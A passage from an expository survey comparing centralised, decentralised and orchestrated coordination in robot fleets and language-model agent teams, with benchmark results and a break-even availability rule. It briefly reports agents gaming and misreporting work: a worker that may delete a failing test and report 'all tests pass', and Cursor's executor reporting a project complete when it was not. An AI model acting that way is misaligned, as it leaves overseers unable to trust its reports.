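The method removes the need for a coordinator to direct the robots, but each robot still needs the information a coordinator would have: the complete current state, how the world responds to every action, and what its partner prefers. The calculation took about one second per role change for two robots. For six robots with the same options, it would have to cover 8⁶ = 262,144 combinations. There may be several equilibria, such as one in which robot 1 leads and one in which robot 2 does. Yang and colleagues start the search at a random point, so the robots should use the same random seed. Otherwise, they might find different equilibria and both decide to lead.

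### A coordinator that every agent can simulate

Agents usually share some information but not all of it. For this case, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide what each agent knows into common information c, which all agents have, and private information pᵢ. They then imagine a coordinator that sees only c. It can't pick actions directly, since it doesn't know what each agent sees, so it gives each agent a "prescription", a rule Γᵢ that specifies an action for every possible pᵢ:

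(Γ₁, …, Γₙ) = d(c), and then aᵢ = Γᵢ(pᵢ).

Because the coordinator's method d uses only c, every agent can run it to find its own rule, so the real team needs no coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the team can do as well as the imaginary coordinator, because every strategy for one corresponds to a strategy for the other with the same expected cost.

This can make planning much easier. Suppose two robots both hear which of two stations is open, and each also sees whether its own aisle is blocked before choosing the direct route or a detour. A strategy specifies one of two actions in each of four situations, so each robot has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. The imaginary coordinator can treat the two announcements separately. For each announcement, a robot has 2² = 4 rules for choosing a route based on its aisle, and the pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations,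 so there are 16 + 16 = 32 to check.

Over many steps, the coordinator maintains a single probability distribution over the state and the agents' private information. This gives a decentralised team the common belief state it would otherwise lack, so planners can use methods designed for a single decision-maker. The approach applies to teams that share all their information after a fixed delay or every s steps.

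The number of rules can still be very large. A robot with five actions and ten possible private histories has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible rules at a single step. Longer gaps between exchanges increase the number further, because more private history builds up in the meantime. If the agents share nothing, the imaginary coordinator has no observations to respond to and has to fix the whole plan in advance. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes the approach as suited to a subclass of decentralised problems.

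The result shows that a real coordinator can add something an ideal team couldn't do for itself only if it knows something that not all the agents know. COPA's players can't simulate their coach because only the coach sees the whole map. They could if the operator broadcast the map to them and their copies of the coach's network used the same random numbers.

Every robot has to receive the broadcast, though. If news of a station change reaches five robots but not the sixth, the five may still treat it as common information. The sixth then simulates a coordinator that still has the old station marked as open, and takes a role that no longer fits with the others.

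## Orchestrators in teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as GPT or Claude reads text, decides what to do next and uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor. When several agents share a job, one often acts as the orchestrator. It divides the job into tasks, gives each to another agent (a worker) and combines the results. This is a form of mixed execution, as in COPA.

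Developers rarely train these agents as a team, so the workers have no chance to learn what a private code means or who usually does what. The orchestrator instead sends written instructions, which any capable model can follow. New members are therefore much less of a problem than they were for COPA's coach, since the orchestrator only has to write one more task for each.

However, the coach sees the true state, while an orchestrator works mostly from each worker's own summary of its history. If two different histories lead to the same summary, the orchestrator sends the same reply to both. For example, a worker that reports "all tests pass" may have fixed a bug or deleted the test that revealed it. The orchestrator can inspect the code itself, but this fills its context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) with details of the work it delegated.

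An orchestrated team of language-model agents has to outperform a single agent as well as a team of peers. One robot can't serve six aisles at once, but one language-model agent can often do a whole job alone, without having to explain anything to a teammate.

### An orchestrator, a group of peers or a single agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared these options in 260 configurations, each of which combines one model, one benchmark and one of five arrangements:

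- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step joins together without comparing them;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator divides the task and checks the results, and the workers don't message each other;
- a decentralised team, in which all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they settle on an answer;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and some messages between workers.

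All five had the same tools and prompts, and about the same total computation. The table shows how two of the team arrangements changed the success rate, relative to a single agent, on five of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
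| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

These figures come from the April 2026 version. Many citations still use figures from the first version (December 2025), which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks.

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one worker can read regulatory news while a second searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings. Crafting an item is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one worker and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only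 the third worker did anything necessary.

Whether a team had an orchestrator or only peers affected success much less than the task did. In financial analysis, both kinds of team beat the single agent by more than 25 percentage points, and teams with an orchestrator beat teams of peers by only about 2. Teams of peers were ahead by about 3 points in web browsing and 5 in crafting. Averaged over all six benchmarks, success rates were 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for teams with an orchestrator and 47.7% for teams of peers. The small differences on software issues mean little, because each configuration attempted only 20 of them.

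Kim and colleagues consider their most robust result to be that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The averages fit this rule only loosely. In office tasks, teams of peers still did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time. On the sixth benchmark, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet adding an orchestrator lowered the success rate by 19.2%.

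Kim and colleagues tested nine models, ranging from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since superseded all of them. The newer models may be better orchestrators, but they can also do more on their own, so it is hard to predict whether working in a team would help them more or less.

### What the overhead and error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report a coordination overhead of 285% for centralised teams and 263% for decentralised ones. These percentages match the increase in turns over a single agent, where a turn is one agent reasoning and responding once. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralised team 27.7, and (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2 = 2.85. Every arrangement had about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per trial, which allowed about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent but only about 170 for a centralised team. Part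 of the teams' poor performance therefore comes from the fixed budget. An operator with a larger budget could avoid shortening the reasoning in each turn, but would pay more for computation.

The paper also gives an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. The factors therefore can't be ratios of each team's failure rate to the single agent's, though they are easily read that way.

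The factors are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text of the agents' execution traces. Kim and colleagues report a separate ratio for failed tasks, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates give 0.630/0.534 = 1.18 for independent agents and 0.537/0.534 = 1.01 for centralised teams. An orchestrator that checks results seems better than no checking, since centralised teams succeeded 9 percentage points more often than independent agents. But the independent agents are a weak comparison because they didn't take a vote. Peers who debated also did as well as the orchestrator.

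Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict how often a configuration succeeds. It explains about 37% of the variance in configurations held out from the fitting. A version that uses only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full model is more useful for choosing an arrangement, since it correctly predicts the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, but these come from the same six benchmarks. For a new kind of task, testing a single agent first is better than relying on the formula.

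### Settings between central and decentralised control

Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, looked for an arrangement between fully central and fully decentralised coordination that would work better than either. They used one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents throughout. In the most centralised arrangement, a controller plans the work, picks an agent for each step and reviews the results. In the most decentralised one, whichever agent holds the question decides whether to answer it, split it or pass it on.

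Thirteen intermediate settings use an extra component, the Coordinator, which divides the question into parts, sends each part to either the central controller or the decentralised agents with a set probability, and assembles the answers. The settings differ in this probability and in how finely the Coordinator divides the question. The agents keep a memory of practice questions, and Peng and colleagues tested one benchmark with two different memories, making six cases in total.

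In five of the six, the best of the 15 settings was one in between. This sounds like strong support for a middle way, but 13 of the 15 settings were in between. If all of them were equally good and luck decided the ranking, one in between would come first 13/15, or 87%, of the time. It would do so in at least five of six cases with probability

(13/15)⁶ + 6 × (13/15)⁵ × (2/15) ≈ 0.81.

Each figure averages only two or three runs on 90 to 168 questions, so luck could easily play a part, and the count of five out of six is weak evidence. The accuracies are more informative. The fourth column in the table shows the setting in which the Coordinator divides the question but sends almost every part to the central controller.

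| Case | Central end | Decentralised end | Divided, then central | Best in between | Settings in between that beat both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 0 of 13 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 3 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), memory of BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 2 of 13 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory of MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 12 of 13 |
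| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 13 of 13 |
| SMFR (problems with two investors) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 13 of 13 |

In the last three cases, nearly every intermediate setting beat both extremes, often by a wide margin, so luck is not a good explanation. Luck may well explain the results for AIME and for MMLU-Pro with a memory of BBH, where only two or three intermediate settings beat both extremes. In the MMLU-Pro case, the best setting led by 1.5 percentage points, or two to three questions out of 168.

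But the larger gains seem to come from having the Coordinator divide the question and assemble the answer, rather than from mixing central and decentralised control. The Coordinator divides the question at all 13 intermediate settings but at neither end. The central controller does practically all the work in both the "Central end" and "Divided, then central" columns. The main difference is that in the second, the Coordinator first divides the question and afterwards assembles the answer. Adding this step raised accuracy in five of the six cases, by between 7 and 53 points. Moving from there to the best intermediate setting added at most 14 more. Peng and colleagues say that the results do not show that mixing causes the gains, and that dividing the task may have contributed.

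The experiment therefore gives some support to having a central component divide the work, but hardly any to a compromise over who controls the rest. Even the support for dividing the work is tentative, because a score of 21.7% on BBH, where the same model reached 95.3% in another arrangement, is low enough to suggest a fault in that particular controller. Dividing the question may have partly worked around that fault.

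The decentralised agents did best on BBH when they received the whole question. They may have needed no Coordinator because their memory came from BBH practice questions. But with a memory of MMLU-Pro, they were still unreliable on that benchmark, scoring about 46% in one run and 82% in the other.

### What developers of coding teams tried

Developers have also reported on much larger jobs, including designs that failed. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has run hundreds of agents at a time on a single program. Lin's first design, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, had no leader. The agents used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Lin then replaced the locks with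 a check that rejected a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still picked small, safe tasks, and none took on the hard ones.

A similar design worked better for Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler with no orchestrator. They generated 140 million tokens, compared with 4,800 per trial in Kim and colleagues' tests. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file with the task's name to the shared code repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second one choose another. Each claim locked only one task, whereas Lin's agents all had to wait for the same file, which may explain part of the difference in results.

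Carlini's team got stuck when it tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, the agents had hundreds of separate test failures to work on, but compiling the kernel was one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The identical agents in the lane game had the same problem, and Carlini also solved it with randomness. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, an established compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs. The agents still needed no orchestrator, but a person had to notice that they were no longer working on separate problems.

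Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version with leaders, in which a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent called the executor handed out the tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This resolved many of the earlier problems, but every round had to wait for the slowest worker. Agents whose tasks had become outdated sometimes continued in the wrong direction until the next round.

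The next version had no separate planner, and the executor could revise its plan at any time. The executor had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and judge when the project was finished. It started to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself, assign only a few narrow tasks, and report that the project was complete when it wasn't. Lin attributes these failures to the executor having too many roles at once.

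Cursor settled on a tree design. A root planner divides the job and writes no code. It can pass part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part further. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and sends one report to the planner that requested the task. A team of this kind ran for a week without help and made most of the changes to an experimental web browser.

The tree also failed in ways that Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Some planners accidentally built the same component in different ways, and others kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor asked the team to rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version of the system produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits in under two hours, and Cursor had to pause it. A revised version produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

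Under the revised rules, planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two parts of the tree decided the same question. They recorded their decisions in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolved conflicting edits. These changes gave the team both more direction and more shared information. Across four choices of models, the revised teams passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old teams. Cursor changed many things at once, including the version-control system, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better coordination. Cursor also sells coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that large teams work.

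Cursor found that only the planner needed an expensive model. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and a cheap model for the workers cost $1,339, while a team that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565 and did about equally well. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web browsing, where a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. This may be because workers searching the web have to judge what they find, whereas Cursor's planners had settled the difficult questions before the workers began.

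### A shared record in place of a main agent

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the weaknesses of the shared task list. In their system, DeLM, each agent can hold only one unfinished task at a time. The agents also share a log. They can add entries to it but can't alter old ones. An entry might record a fact and the evidence for it, or an approach that failed. An agent that finds an error in a result adds an entry about it, which the others see the next time they read the log.

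The table compares DeLM with standard coding tools on ten long tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark. In the second row, a main agent could hand work to subagents.

| Arrangement | GPT-6-Astra: accuracy | GPT-6-Astra: cost per task | Claude Opus 5.5: accuracy | Claude Opus 5.5: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.7% | $9.01 | 81.7% | $20.31 |
| Main agent with subagents | 71.7% | $25.80 | 80.0% | $30.88 |
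| DeLM with two agents | 85.0% | $13.65 | 93.3% | $17.91 |

The subagents raised the cost and did not improve accuracy. They were unaware of one another and repeated parts of the same investigation. The main agent then added more rounds of testing and review.

DeLM's lead of 12 to 13 points is little more than one task in ten. Mao and colleagues also chose tasks that took a single agent a long time, where they expected coordination to matter. They only added a sentence to the main agent's prompt telling it to use subagents. This fairly reflects what most users would get, though it is a weak test of how good an orchestrator could be, given how many versions Lin needed.

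DeLM also has some central direction. The first agent to start reserves part of the job for itself and lists the remaining tasks for the others. Unlike an orchestrator, it does this only once and then works like the other agents. If it stops before finishing the list, the next agent takes over.

A shared list works only if the agents know they share a job. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested pairs of requests from different programmers that affect the same code. In the contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions to the two requests clash, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests succeeded 62% of the time. Two agents that received one request each and didn't know about each other succeeded 16% of the time. Giving the two agents a message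 channel closed only a small part of the gap. They wrote about the right things, but some read their messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

Mediratta and colleagues also tested an orchestrator that saw both requests but had to delegate each one to a separate agent. The table gives average success rates for six combinations of coding tools and open-weight models. In the complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together.

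| Who sees what | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees both requests and does the work | 60% | 72% |
| An orchestrator sees both and delegates | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents see one request each | 19% | 53% |

This is the clearest evidence here that a global view helps language-model agents. The orchestrator recovered about two thirds of what the separate agents lost on contradictory pairs and about a third on complementary ones. The remaining loss occurred because some of what the orchestrator knew did not make it into the workers' code.

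Mediratta and colleagues don't recommend an orchestrator for large projects, though. Thousands of programmers may send requests to the same codebase, and an orchestrator that had to collect them all would delay work and become a single point of failure. Cursor's tree of planners avoids some of these problems, but all of its work came from one set of instructions.

### When the orchestrator is slow or wrong

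Suppose, for illustration, that a worker needs ten minutes for each task and the orchestrator needs one minute to read a report and write the next task. The orchestrator can then keep about ten workers busy. With a hundred workers, about ninety will be waiting at any time. Cursor had this problem with an agent called the integrator, which checked and merged every change. Hundreds of workers had to send their changes through this one agent, and Lin removed it. The orchestrator can also spend time waiting for its workers. On one of Mao and colleagues' tasks, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for its subagents.

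Subplanners relieve the bottleneck, since ten of them can supervise ten workers each. But every level adds another summary. If each summary keeps 90% of the details that matter, a root planner two levels above the workers receives only 81% of them.

Combining results is a weak point even in small teams. *SwarmBench* (2026) used a language model to grade ten models on how well they divided a job, delegated it and combined the results. Combining was the main bottleneck on tasks that depend on merging many partial answers. A model can also plan its delegation well and still fail to complete the work. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80% for the structure of its delegation but completed only 30% of its tasks. Most of the models tested, especially those with small context windows, couldn't keep a long series of delegated steps coherent, though stronger models have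 appeared since.

An orchestrator's mistakes are more dangerous than a worker's because they affect every worker. If each of five workers independently misreads its task 10% of the time, an average of half a task fails per job, and all five fail together once in 100,000 jobs. If the workers are perfect but the orchestrator misreads the job 10% of the time, the average loss is the same, but all five tasks fail together in one job out of ten. Comparing the workers' answers can expose a worker's mistake, because most of the other workers will be right, but not the orchestrator's, because all the answers will agree.

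Lin saw this in the browser project. A vague instruction to implement the official web specifications led agents to work deep into obscure features, and the first version's design couldn't be extended into a complete browser. Lin blames the initial instructions, which came from people, but a planner's instructions spread through the tree in the same way. The workers couldn't object because they knew nothing about the project beyond their own tasks.

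Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs and may reinforce each other's errors. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its workers may therefore approve a mistake it would have made itself. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* how one invented fact or misdirected message can set off a chain of failures that makes the original mistake hard to trace.

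Cursor's later system uses several reviewers that run on different models and see different information. One might read a worker's full transcript, while another sees only the finished code. Lin suspects that this setup contributed a lot to the quality of the results, but reports no test without it.

Cursor also lets workers depart from the plan in some cases. A worker that thinks a central piece of code needs changing may edit it, even outside its own task, if it leaves a comment explaining why. Other agents' code then stops compiling until they read the comment and adapt. This lets the worker act on something the planner didn't know, like a robot that may refuse an aisle it finds blocked, but it creates extra work for its teammates.

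## Whether the gains justify depending on a coordinator

A coordinator can raise a team's reward, but the team then suffers when the coordinator fails or makes a mistake. Lee and colleagues argue that some teams should have one anyway, and that researchers are too quick to leave it out. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some teams must reassign their members during execution because conditions change.
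2. The agents' local histories don't reveal these changes.
3. Training can't add a channel that is missing during execution.
4. Many operators already collect data about the whole team while it works.
5. For those operators, leaving out the channel is therefore the wrong default.

A team has what Lee and colleagues call a "recoverability gap" when it has no way to realign during execution. The robots have this gap if they can't find out that the open packing station has changed, however well they learned to deliver to the old one.

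The argument applies to teams with one operator and a shared reward that run for a long time under central monitoring, such as warehouse robots and cloud computing schedulers. It doesn't apply to self-driving cars that each plan for themselves. Lee and colleagues also accept centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) where agents barely affect one another or communication is unreliable.

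Even within these limits, the conclusion follows only if the team also gains more from the channel than it loses by depending on it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinator adds overhead, delay and a new way to fail, but they don't work out when the gains outweigh these drawbacks.

### Objections to the premises

The experimental support for the first two premises comes from the constructed lane game with hidden changes. The game assumes both premises, so it can't show how often they hold in practice. Lee and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks have fixed goals and short episodes, and report a final score rather than how quickly a team recovers from a change. That explains why there is so little evidence. The second premise is still doubtful for many real teams, because they may notice a change themselves when a delivery fails.

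The most direct of the three objections that Lee and colleagues answer is that CTDE may be good enough with larger networks and more training data. They reply that training can improve a policy only within the limits of what the agents can observe. This is right for facts that an agent cannot infer from its history, but the anonymous agents that collide in their example need only ID numbers to avoid this, not a communication channel.

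Poor results also don't prove that the agents lack information, since better training alone can help a lot, as it did with HOLA. An operator can test whether a hidden fact matters by giving it to the agents in a simulator and retraining them. If they barely improve, a channel that carries this fact probably won't help much either, although the agents may have failed to learn how to use it.

The second objection is that hierarchical methods such as ALMA already have a high-level component that assigns tasks. Lee and colleagues reply that such methods usually offer either reusable behaviours or high-level guidance, but not both, and tie the guidance to one algorithm. They want researchers to treat the channel, its update frequency and its failures as part of the problem.

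This objection is more about the novelty of their proposal than the need for a coordinator. COPA fits most of their description, and they don't cite it. Their reply is most persuasive about evaluation. Liu and colleagues reported how COPA performs when messages become rare, but not how its players perform without the coach. An operator needs to know that before depending on a coach.

The third objection is that agents can share what they know without a coordinator. Lee and colleagues reply that if the agents can reach the whole team, the operator already has the equipment to collect everything in one place, and if they can reach only their neighbours, each still lacks information about the rest of the team. They add that after a failure, it is hard for the learning algorithm to separate bad actions from bad communication. They also mention two familiar problems: a learned communication code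 may break when the team changes, and the number of messages rises as the team grows.

The dilemma doesn't show that a well-connected team needs a coordinator, because the agents could instead share a log or receive the same broadcast. A coordinator's learned signals can also be just as hard to train and just as dependent on familiar partners, as they were in one version of CORD. Designers can avoid both problems by specifying the messages themselves, with or without a coordinator. Large teams do have a reason to use a coordinator, because the number of messages grows with the size of the team.

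### What deployed systems decide centrally

The fourth premise is the easiest to check. The three systems below all divide decisions between a central component and local ones. *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes the Kiva system, in which robots carry shelves to workers. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026) is the current text of VDA 5050, published by the German automotive industry association. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for ordering stock at Amazon.

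| System | Central decisions | Local decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kiva warehouses | Which robot, shelf and station to use for each order | Each robot's task steps, path and motion |
| Factory fleets under VDA 5050 | Orders, traffic, charging, and routes for robots that follow set paths | Each robot's localisation and driving, and its path if it navigates freely |
| Amazon's inventory method | Prices for shared storage and delivery capacity | How much of each product to order |

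In a Kiva warehouse, a program called the Job Manager makes the central decisions. When Wurman and colleagues write that the system has "no single point of failure", they mean that if one robot breaks down, the others keep working. If the Job Manager stopped, the robots would presumably finish their current tasks and then have nothing to do. In the paper's example of a book warehouse, 25 workers each pick 500 order lines an hour, with two lines to a box, so an hour without new tasks would delay about 6,250 boxes.

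VDA 5050 specifies how far a robot may go on its own. Fleet control, the central system, can divide a robot's route into two parts. The robot may drive the first part, called the base, but must stop at its end unless fleet control has extended it. The second part, the horizon, shows where the robot will probably go next and can still change. Fleet control can't alter a base it has already sent, because the wireless link is unreliable and the robot may already have driven it. A robot that loses its connection finishes the base and then stops.

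*An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical base length of up to about 6 metres and typical speeds of 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second. At those speeds, a disconnected robot can drive for only about four to nine seconds. A longer base would let it drive for longer but give fleet control less freedom to respond if conditions changed.

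A robot must ask permission before it enters certain zones, and it must stay out if no answer arrives in time. If its permission expires while it is inside, the zone's settings determine whether it stops, continues or leaves. By default, it stops and reports an error.

Lee and colleagues suggest that an agent that receives no new signals could fall back on its own decentralised policy, but VDA 5050 does not provide for this. Robots do handle immediate dangers themselves. The safety controller that van Duijkeren and colleagues describe can override any motion command, so a robot can brake for a person without contacting fleet control.

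VDA 5050 also requires robots to report their status whenever something relevant happens, and at least every 30 seconds, which supports the premise that operators have team-wide data. But it doesn't guarantee that status reports or orders are delivered, so data that are adequate for monitoring may not be reliable enough for coordination. A lost report may hardly matter to a person watching a dashboard, but a coordinator might use the robot's outdated position to plan every robot's next move.

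The popularity of central control is only indirect evidence that it works better. Factories with mixed fleets may have chosen it because it was the only arrangement that all their robots supported. A typical factory has 50 to 200 robots of four to eight types, often from different suppliers, and van Duijkeren et al. (2023) noted that no open standard let robots coordinate directly with one another. Robots are gaining some independence, though. VDA (2026) announced that version 3.0 is the first to account for key features of robots that navigate freely.

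Results from Amazon suggest that robots may need little global information beyond their goals. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) compares four models that predict how warehouse robots will move over the next minute. The training data came from hundreds of thousands of robots, which receive their tasks from a central coordinator. A model whose input covered only nearby robots and objects had an average position error of 8.7 metres, while one that processed the whole floor as an image had an error of 25 metres, despite having nine times as many parameters.

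The models differed in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of local versus global information. The data also included each robot's goal, so the local model already had the result of the coordinator's decision. The models predicted movement rather than controlling it, but the result fits an arrangement in which a central system sets goals and the robots respond to their surroundings.

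In Amazon's inventory method, the central signal is a price. Thousands of products may share one building's storage space, and planning all their orders together would take too much computation. A network called the neural coordinator forecasts a price λ for each unit of capacity, and a buying policy then decides on each product separately, using

value of an order = expected profit − λ × capacity used.

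Suppose an order would earn 5 and take up 2 units of storage. It is worth placing if storage is priced at 2 per unit, since its value is then 5 − 4 = 1, but not at 3, where its value is −1. As the price rises, the products that earn the least per unit of space drop out first. A single price for all products can therefore divide the space among them, which it couldn't do among identical agents.

Eisenach and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over classic methods. They tested the system on past data with simulated capacity limits, because Amazon has only one historical record of its actual limits. The neural coordinator replaces an older method that also set prices centrally, so the results are better evidence about how a central coordinator should work than about whether to have one.

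Lee and colleagues also cite the system that restocks Alibaba's Tmall shopping platform. It manages more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attributes its improvements to building classical inventory rules into the learned policy, so they are not evidence for using a coordinator.

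Overall, the fourth premise holds for the kinds of systems Lee and colleagues have in mind. But many of these systems already use central control, so the default that Lee and colleagues criticise is mainly a habit among researchers.

### Reasons to do without a coordinator

Lee and colleagues accept that CTDE suits teams with no dependable link, so the disagreement is about teams whose links usually work.

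Even with a good link, a coordinator is an attractive target because an attacker who controls it can redirect the whole team with signals that look normal, rather than just mislead the teammates of one compromised robot. Lee and colleagues generally assume a trustworthy coordinator and acknowledge that mixed execution does not itself protect against corrupted signals. VDA leaves cybersecurity out of its standard, so operators have to arrange it themselves. A robot's safety controller should still prevent many collisions, but it can't detect that the robot is taking the wrong shelf to the wrong station.

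Akman and Kucharski, who developed PC3D, have a different reason for leaving out the coordinator. They keep what they call the "execution contract" fixed, meaning that agents still act only on their local histories, and ask how much agents can gain from better training. This makes comparisons fairer, whereas COPA's lead over A-QMIX combines the benefit of a coach with that of seeing the whole map. It also lets an operator adopt a better method without installing a new link or server. They see the least use for PC3D in teams that can communicate, so their position hardly conflicts with that of Lee and colleagues.

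Designers can also reduce the dependence by giving the central component less to do. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates robot arms controlled by language models. Each arm chooses an action, reports it to a server and starts work. The server uses fixed rules to find conflicts and stops some of the arms. The arms succeeded about as often as arms that negotiated in natural language, with less than a seventieth of the communication.

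If that server fails, the arms can presumably keep working, but nothing stops two of them from reaching for the same object. A VDA 5050 robot waiting for permission instead stays out of the way but gets nothing done. Which design is better depends on whether a collision or a standstill does more harm.

### A break-even rule

An operator can compare the two arrangements with three numbers:

- C, the team's value when the coordinator works;
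- F, the same team's value when the coordinator has failed;
- D, the value of a team built to work without a coordinator.

If the coordinator works for a share p of the time, the team's average value is pC + (1 − p)F. As long as C is greater than F, this exceeds D when

p > (D − F) / (C − F).

In COPA's resource-collection test with five agents, the team scored 175.6 with its coach (C), and A-QMIX, which has no coach, scored 96.9 (D). Liu and colleagues didn't measure how COPA's players would score without their coach (F). If they would score 60, COPA would have a higher average score than A-QMIX as long as the coach worked more than (96.9 − 60)/(175.6 − 60) = 36.9/115.6, or about 32%, of the time.

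The result depends heavily on F and D. In the table below, an F of 0 represents players that stop without their coach, as VDA 5050 robots eventually do. A D of 136 represents a team without a coordinator that closes about half the gap between A-QMIX and COPA.

| Case | D | F | Availability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 96.9 | 60 | 32% |
| Players stop without the coach | 96.9 | 0 | 55% |
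| Better team without a coordinator | 136 | 60 | 66% |
| Both | 136 | 0 | 77% |

D should therefore come from the best team the operator could build without a coordinator, since a weak baseline makes the coordinator look like a safer choice than it is. F could also be higher than assumed. If COPA's players performed at least as well as A-QMIX when they had no coach, the coordinator would be worth using at any level of availability. COPA's players beat A-QMIX even when messages became very rare, but they were still receiving some updates.

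The rule also leaves out the coordinator's running costs. If they come to m per episode, the operator should add m to D. With m = 10 and the original assumptions, the required availability rises from 32% to 41%.

A coordinator that works 99% of the time easily meets all these requirements. The requirement is much stricter when the coordinator adds little and the team can't work without it. If D is 98% of C and F is 0, the coordinator has to work more than 98% of the time, which allows less than 29 minutes of downtime a day.

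### When averages mislead

The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at any time, but the event that changes the situation may also disable the coordinator. For example, a power cut can close a packing station and bring down the wireless network at once. Demand for help can also peak when conditions change, as it did for Waymo's remote workers during the San Francisco blackout.

Suppose a warehouse is stable for 95% of its hours, and in the other 5% something has just changed. The table shows made-up values per hour.

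| Conditions | Coordinator works | Coordinator fails | No coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (95% of hours) | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Just changed (5% of hours) | 100 | 0 | 60 |

In stable hours, the robots can keep their last roles, so a failure does no harm. Averaged over all hours, C is 100, F is 95 and D is 96.1. The rule then requires the coordinator to work only (96.1 − 95)/(100 − 95) = 22% of the time.

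Now suppose the coordinator works 95% of the time. If its failures are random, the team averages 99.75, compared with 96.1 without a coordinator. If every failure falls in an hour when something has just changed, the team averages 95 and would do better without one. Availability is the same in both cases, so the operator also needs to know how often the coordinator works just after a change. In this example, it must work in more than 22% of those hours for the team to do better with it than without it.

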